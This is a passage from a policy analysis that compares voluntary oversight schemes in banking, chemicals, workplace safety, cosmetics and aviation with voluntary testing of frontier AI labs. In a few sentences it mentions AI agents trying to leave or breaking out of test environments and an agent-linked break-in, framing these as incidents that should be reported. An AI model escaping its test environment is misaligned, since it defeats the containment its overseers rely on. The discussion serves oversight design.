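The average facility had 1.7 accidental releases a year beforehand, and disclosure was associated with about 0.35 fewer. For facilities with poor records, the estimated drop was 7%, which could be due to chance. The difference in accidental releases between facilities with good and poor records was only moderately certain. Still, the pattern suggests that self-policing helped competent firms more than struggling ones, and that officials did not go easier on bad firms for disclosing violations. The published version, Toffel and Short (2011), also concluded that firms improved after disclosing.

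Matching cannot rule out every other explanation. A new manager who cared about safety might both disclose an old violation and prevent new spills, in which case the disclosure would not have caused the improvement. The facilities also reported their own accidental releases, so a careless firm could appear safer by failing to count them. But if facilities that disclosed violations counted releases more honestly than the others, the true improvement would be larger than the measured one.

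Toffel and Short argue that a firm's admission of a violation is informative because it is risky, and a firm with much worse to hide may not dare to attract attention. Regulators learn nothing when a firm joins a free programme that anyone can join. The same reasoning suggests how to judge AI labs' cooperation. A lab risks little by signing an agreement it can withdraw from at any time, so signing is weak evidence of good faith. Letting METR report that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own warning threshold could harm Anthropic, so it is better evidence.

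### Which of these conditions hold for frontier AI

These four schemes all lasted, so they make voluntary cooperation look better than a full sample would. Toffel and Short cite a pooled analysis of studies of voluntary environmental programmes, which found that participants did not improve more than other firms. They also report that almost thirty years after the FAA began collecting pilots' reports, it had no formal national way to measure whether the programme worked. The four schemes are therefore better evidence of what keeps cooperation going than of how much harm it prevents.

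In each case, a firm that declined to cooperate had something definite to lose. Crop developers risked having their crops seized, airlines risked being grounded, and factories risked fines. Gene-splicing companies faced no penalty, but bills were before Congress, and the companies volunteered, as the theory of regulatory threats would predict. Nuclear operators had private inspectors backed by a regulator. An AI lab that refuses a test under Executive Order 14409 breaks no rule. It may lose contracts or goodwill, but officials have never said which, and this vagueness makes the threat hard to bargain over. The threat of a law is more credible after the November elections than it was in the summer.

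CAISI also has no penalties to waive, so it cannot copy the EPA's bargain. States could try. New York, for example, could reduce its fines for a developer that reports an incident before anyone else finds it. But its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which a company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in within an hour. The European Union could offer a larger reduction, because a fine of 3% of that company's revenue would be $300 million.

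AI labs' secrets are only partly protected. The law that makes it a crime for federal employees to leak trade secrets covers CAISI's staff just as it covered NIH's. But labs have no published procedure like NIH's for finding out, before they hand over a document, whether the agency could protect it. NIST could write one without waiting for Congress.

Aviation also separates the body that collects safety reports from the one that punishes violations, which AI policy does not. CAISI is part of the department that ordered Fable 5 off the market, and the NSA is part of the one that excluded Anthropic as a supplier. A body with no power over labs could collect reports of near misses, such as an agent that tried and failed to leave its test environment, and pass on the lessons as NASA does. Anonymity would be much harder to provide than in aviation, because there are tens of thousands of airline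 pilots, while an account of an unreleased model's behaviour might point to one of six companies.

Differences in timing also weaken the comparison. A few months of review matters little for a crop that takes years to develop, but an AI developer can lose much of a frontier model's early revenue in that time. NIH was also able to relax its rules because experience showed that the hazards were smaller than scientists had feared, so companies found it easier each year to keep cooperating. UK AISI, by contrast, has found that models are quickly getting better at hacking. The demands on labs that volunteer now will probably grow, and some may stop cooperating when that happens.

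The crop scheme is also a precedent for a public list of tested models, which CAISI does not have. The FDA publishes a list of completed consultations, so a grain buyer can check whether a new variety is on it.

Southwest's conduct came to light because two inspectors defied their managers. A CAISI tester who saw a colleague approve a model without proper checks would find it harder to report, since much of the work is classified and the centre is small enough for managers to guess who had complained. California's law protects employees of AI labs who report dangers, but not federal testers. Staff moves between the centre and the labs are another risk, because the centre hires from the labs, which can pay far more. A ban on such moves would deprive the centre of recruits it needs. The aviation rule is narrower and would suit AI better. Under a similar rule, a former tester could join a lab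 immediately but could not handle that lab's dealings with the government for two years.

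## Industries where voluntary oversight broke down

Airlines and factories that report their own violations do so to regulators who could punish them anyway. In contrast, Wall Street's five largest investment banks agreed in 2004 and 2005 to be supervised by an agency with no legal power over most of their business. By the end of September 2008, each had collapsed, sold itself or become a different kind of bank. People who studied the scheme still disagree about whether it failed because it was voluntary. Voluntary oversight of chemical plants, workplaces and cosmetics also went wrong, for partly different reasons.

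### Five banks choose a supervisor

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, supervised each investment bank's subsidiary that traded securities for customers. No agency supervised the parent company, because Congress gave no agency that power when it rewrote banking law in 1999. The European Union then required foreign financial groups to show that a home regulator supervised the whole group. Groups that could not show this faced significant restrictions on their European business.

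In 2004 the SEC created the voluntary Consolidated Supervised Entities programme. A bank that joined let the SEC examine its parent company and unregulated affiliates, reported regularly on its finances and risks, and agreed to hold enough cash to survive a year without unsecured loans. In return, its trading subsidiary could use the bank's own mathematical models to calculate how much capital to hold against losses, which was more favourable than the standard rule. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley all joined.

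The banks joined to keep their European business and get easier capital rules. Schapiro (2010), in *Testimony Concerning the Lehman Brothers Examiner's Report*, called this "classic regulatory arbitrage" because it let the banks choose their own regulator. She became the SEC's chairman after the programme ended.

### What the SEC's staff saw at Bear Stearns

Bear Stearns was the smallest of the five and depended heavily on mortgage-backed securities. In the week of 10 March 2008, rumours spread that it was short of cash, and lenders stopped renewing even loans backed by good collateral. By Sunday the bank had agreed to sell itself to JP Morgan, with financial support from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

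The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) reports that SEC supervisors knew, before Bear Stearns joined the agency's voluntary supervision program, that the bank's holdings of mortgage securities had been growing for years and had exceeded its internal limits. The supervisors did not try to limit those holdings. The SEC approved the bank's entry in November 2005 before finishing its inspection, as it did for four of the five banks in the program.

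The supervisors also knew that the bank had borrowed heavily. It held about $33 of assets for every dollar of its shareholders' money, so a fall of about 3% in asset values could have wiped out the shareholders' stake. The programme set no limit on this ratio. One former SEC official blamed the programme for lifting an older limit on debt, but SEC staff replied that these banks had long used a different test with no such limit.

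Bear Stearns's risk managers were short of staff and often lacked expertise in mortgages. They sat at the same desks as the traders whose bets they were supposed to question. In the spring of 2006, supervisors saw at one of the bank's subsidiaries the kinds of mortgage losses that would spread across the United States within a year. They discussed the problem with the bank but did not make it reduce its exposure or plan for a collapse of the whole mortgage market. A proper review of its mortgage models was still unfinished when the bank failed.

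The SEC's staff let the banks' internal auditors check important risk controls, although the programme's rule required outside auditors to do this. The inspector general found that the staff had no authority to waive the rule.

Bear Stearns met the programme's capital and cash standards throughout, so stricter enforcement of them would not have saved it. Supervisors had based the standards on the assumption that a bank in trouble could still borrow against good collateral. Bear Stearns's own staff were more realistic, and had been planning since November 2006 for a crisis in which the bank might be unable to borrow this way.

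The inspector general concluded that the programme had failed in its mission, but did not claim that weak supervision caused the collapse. The SEC division in charge called the report fundamentally flawed. It said it had in effect built a ten-foot levee where international standards required eight feet, and then faced a fifteen-foot storm surge. That is a fair defence of the cash requirement, but it does not explain why supervisors did not act on the mortgage risk they had noticed.

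### Whether the right to leave was to blame

The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the CSE programme on 26 September 2008, the day after the inspector general reported. In *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), Cox said the previous six months had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". He said the banks' freedom to withdraw had weakened the programme and made its mandate seem smaller.

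Lehman could have left the SEC's voluntary supervision programme, but European regulators would then have supervised it. Anton Valukas, whom the bankruptcy court appointed to investigate Lehman's failure, argued in *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner* (2010) that this gave the SEC real authority, which it did not use.

Lehman had told the SEC that it could not exceed its overall risk limit under any circumstances. In October 2007, SEC staff learned that the bank was more than 20% over the limit, which it had recently raised. According to Valukas, the staff asked only whether the right people inside Lehman knew. Lehman eventually ended the breaches by raising the limit again.

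The SEC also knew that Lehman's stress tests, which estimate losses in a crisis, left out commercial property, one of the bank's riskiest holdings. The tests Lehman shared showed losses below $4 billion in every case. When the bank experimented with including the missing assets, estimated losses reached $9.4 billion in one test and $13.4 billion in another.

Valukas's argument is stronger. SEC staff told the inspector general that they had always believed they could make a bank raise capital or shrink its balance sheet. Schapiro later conceded that the agency "could have pushed the limits" of its authority further, as Courthouse News reported. Cox also had a reason to blame the law rather than the agency he ran.

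Regulators with full legal powers failed in the same years. ForexLive's *Fed, SEC Failed To Clamp Down On Excesses In Financial Sector* reports that the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and other regulators could have restrained Citigroup's excesses but did not. Cox (2010) pointed out that his programme had borrowed the Federal Reserve's standard for a well-capitalised bank. A compulsory programme with the same standards and staff might have done no better.

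The voluntary design still did some harm. The SEC had to attract the banks, which it did by offering easier capital rules. It also took on the work without dedicated funding from Congress, and asked for it only after Bear Stearns had collapsed. Schapiro says the programme had about 21 staff when it ended, ten of whom monitored the banks. She also doubts that anything the SEC did after March 2008 could have prevented Lehman's bankruptcy, so the SEC's best chance to act probably came while the banks were still profitable.

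### Chemical companies that policed themselves

In December 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American company Union Carbide owned most of the business that ran the plant. A few years later, the American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes on preventing pollution, running plants safely and dealing openly with neighbours. Basta, writing in a trade magazine, mentions the argument that the industry wanted to head off "an avalanche of regulation".

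Every member of the association had to pledge to follow the codes, and members made most of the country's basic chemicals. But they assessed their own progress and sent the results to the association in confidence. Although the association could expel a company that ignored the codes, it had no record of doing so in the programme's first decade.

Economists and management scholars could test the programme only because of a separate law. Since 1987, American factories above a certain size have had to report their toxic chemical releases to the government, which publishes the figures. Researchers could therefore compare members' releases with those of companies that had never joined.

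King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, using data up to 1996 on more than 3,000 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each plant's releases by toxicity and compared the total with what was typical for a plant of that size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of the program. The whole industry was getting cleaner, but members improved more slowly than non-members.

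Poor performers might join a voluntary scheme to avoid being judged on their own records. Suppose membership costs $1 million a year and the public treats all members alike. A company that would lose $5 million a year if people judged it on its own record gains $4 million by joining. A clean company that the public already trusts would pay $1 million and gain nothing. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) identifies this problem, adverse selection, as one of three that such schemes face. The others are moral hazard, where members make less effort once they have joined, and free riding, where companies benefit from the industry's better reputation without doing their share.

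If dirtier companies are more likely to join, simply comparing members with non-members cannot show whether the programme made any difference. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the two effects with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They predicted whether a company would join from facts about its other plants, which should influence that decision without directly affecting pollution at the plant under study.

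"Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution? Responsible Care in the Chemical Industry" (2013) estimated that membership in Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary program, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants whose owners had not joined. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across the sample, so the increase was equivalent to losing more than three years of that decline. The estimate assumes that conditions at a company's other plants are linked to a plant's pollution only through the company's decision to join. That assumption is open to doubt, because a company that runs its other plants badly may run this one badly too, whether or not it is a member.

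The same economists found a much better result for safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which covers 2,963 plants, found that membership reduced accidents by about three a year for every 100 plants. One likely reason is that an explosion costs the owner money and gets news coverage, while routine emissions appear in an annual table that few people read. If so, an AI lab in a voluntary scheme will work harder to prevent a break-in that everyone would trace to its agents than a harm that nobody could trace.

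Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a substantial academic debate over other voluntary pollution programmes, with some researchers finding real reductions and others finding none. Responsible Care's pollution results are at the bad end of that range.

The industry replied to King and Lenox that the programme had changed. A spokesman told the Duke Chronicle, for *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that outsiders would now verify members' security measures. From 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, every participant needed certification from an independent third party.

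Certification meant that members were no longer the only judges of their own work, and it gave the association clear grounds for acting against a company that failed. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King credits his research with Lenox for helping the programme improve. But certifiers check whether a company has the required management system, not whether it pollutes less than its rivals, so one of the dirtier companies in an industry could still pass. Members also hire their own certifiers, the same arrangement that produced many false readings from auditors in Gujarat.

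### Workplaces excused from inspection

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces safety law at millions of American workplaces and can inspect only a small fraction of them each year. In 1982 it started the Voluntary Protection Programs to recognise the workplaces with the best safety practices. After a workplace applies, a team of three to five people visits for about four days. The team sometimes includes volunteers from companies already in the programme. If the site has a good safety system and fewer injuries than its industry's average, OSHA approves it and stops inspecting it routinely. Inspectors still come after a death, a serious accident or a worker's complaint.

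Under its Voluntary Protection Programs, OSHA exempts approved sites from routine inspections. This is sensible if the sites really are safe, because inspectors can spend their time elsewhere. The number of approved sites more than doubled, from 1,039 in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008. OSHA's headquarters encouraged this growth by giving each region a yearly target for new approvals. Some regional heads said they would struggle to expand further with the staff they had.

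In *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), the Government Accountability Office identified 30 participating sites where a total of 32 workers had died between January 2003 and August 2008. OSHA let 17 of the sites stay in the programme until their next scheduled review. Five withdrew, five received conditional status for a year, and OSHA had not finished investigating the other three.

One site that remained in the programme had three fatal accidents in five years. At another, inspectors investigating a death found ten violations, seven of them serious and one involving discrepancies in the site's injury records. OSHA kept the second site in the top tier, which is for workplaces that "successfully protect employees from fatality, injury, and illness".

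The deaths do not show that these workplaces were unusually dangerous. The programme covered about 885,000 workers by 2008 and fewer before that, so 32 deaths in under six years is very roughly one a year per 100,000 workers. The national rate was about four, although that includes farming, logging and other work far more dangerous than the work at most approved sites. GAO's more serious finding is that OSHA could not reliably tell when a site no longer deserved its status.

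Injury rates were the main test for staying in the programme, and they were often wrong or too high. At 12% of sites, at least one three-year average injury rate was above the industry average. One site reported 10 injuries and illnesses a year per 100 workers, against an industry average of 2.4. The rate a site reported differed from the rate OSHA found on its visit in 35% of the cases GAO could compare. Some workers said managers used the programme's injury targets to pressure them not to report injuries.

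OSHA admitted in 2009 that it had not adequately dealt with criticisms GAO made five years earlier, according to IndustryWeek's *OSHA to Re-evaluate Safety Recognition Program* (2009). It had commissioned a study of the programme's effects, but only 34% of sites completed the questionnaire and nobody checked their answers. In August 2009, OSHA's acting head ordered regional offices to tighten their procedures (Barab, 2009, *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs*).

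The main problem was that approval reduced the scrutiny that might have shown the approval was a mistake. Voluntary entry mattered less, because safety law applied to every site throughout, and OSHA could inspect any of them, fine them or remove them from the program. The growth targets probably made this worse, because they gave regions a reason to spend scarce staff time approving new sites instead of rechecking old ones.

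### Cosmetics companies that never registered

In the early 1970s the FDA invited cosmetics companies to register their factories and list the ingredients of their products. The agency has never approved most cosmetics before sale, so it meant to use the register to find out who was making what. Companies gained little by registering and lost nothing if they didn't, and by the late 1980s fewer than half of American manufacturers had registered.

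Cosmetics companies had no duty to pass complaints on to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so the agency could not see harm building up. By 2016 it had received 127 reports from customers who used WEN hair conditioner, many of whom said their hair had fallen out. When officials inspected the companies behind WEN, they learned of more than 21,000 complaints that customers had sent directly to the companies.

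The FDA also could not order a cosmetics recall. In 2019 it found asbestos in make-up from Claire's, a chain popular with girls, and asked the company to recall the products. Claire's disputed the tests and at first refused, so the agency could only warn the public. The company agreed to the recall soon afterwards.

Congress changed the law on cosmetics in December 2022. Factories must now register and companies must list their products, although many small businesses are exempt. Companies must also report serious injuries within 15 business days and keep records showing that their products are safe. The FDA can order recalls, and it can make it illegal to sell a dangerous factory's products by suspending the factory's registration. By early 2025 companies had listed more than half a million products, many times the number on the voluntary register.

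Of the four failures, the cosmetics register is the easiest to blame on voluntary participation. The missing companies had chosen not to take part, and many joined once a law required it. Yet the same agency's voluntary consultations on genetically modified crops reach nearly every developer, because there are few developers and their buyers are demanding. By contrast, thousands of companies sell cosmetics, and few shoppers had heard of the register.

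Frontier AI looks more like the crop business, with a few well-known developers and large customers. Smaller and foreign developers are more like the cosmetics companies, and a voluntary scheme built around six large labs could miss them as their models improve. The 2022 law also took half a century to arrive, so a weak voluntary scheme may not be replaced quickly by a better law.

### Which of these weaknesses frontier AI shares

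| Weakness | Where it did most damage | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor performers join for cover | Responsible Care | Possible, but outsiders cannot check |
| No penalty for breaking a promise | Responsible Care before certification | Present in the White House Accord and the testing agreements |
| Rewards that reduce scrutiny | Workplace safety; the banks' easier capital rules | Mostly absent, but several proposals would add them |
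| Freedom to stay out or leave | Cosmetics; less clearly the banks | Present |
| Officials see a danger and do not act | Investment banks; workplace safety | The testers have no power to act |

Outsiders could identify the chemical industry's poor performers because the law required companies to publish their emissions, whether or not they belonged to the industry's voluntary program. AI developers face no comparable requirement, and California's law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. If every large developer had to publish the same few figures, such as how often its agents broke out of test environments, researchers could find out whether the labs that volunteer for testing are safer than those that refuse.

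Lehman's conduct shows a weakness in audits that check a company against its own rules, as the Accord's auditors will and Ball's private auditors would at first. A lab about to break its plan could pass by weakening the plan, just as Lehman raised its limits. An auditor could guard against this by publishing every change that loosens a plan, with its date and reason, and by judging the lab against the old version for several months after the change.

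No frontier lab is yet excused from inspection in return for cooperating, mainly because American officials do not inspect labs. Protecting certified labs from lawsuits would have a similar effect, since lawsuits are one of the few ways outsiders can find out what went wrong inside a company. OSHA's experience suggests that any such protection should lapse automatically after a serious incident and return only after someone other than the original auditor has reviewed the lab. Officials should also not judge a testing programme by how many labs sign up or how many evaluations it completes, because staff with a target for approvals have a reason to overlook problems.

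The SEC had 21 staff with authority over five banks, but they hesitated to use it. CAISI, with about 30 people in mid-2026, had no authority over anyone, so other officials decided whether to act against Fable 5. Giving CAISI more staff would help it find dangers, but unless someone has to respond to its findings in writing, they could lead to no action, as happened with the SEC's notes on Bear Stearns' mortgages.

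The banks' right to leave did less harm than Cox believed, because leaving would have exposed them to European supervision. An AI lab that withdraws from American testing faces no such consequence, since the European Commission has the same powers over it either way. Europe could change that by accepting American test results in place of some of its own checks, so that a lab that left would face more European checks. The Commission would first need to see the results, and American officials currently publish almost none of them.
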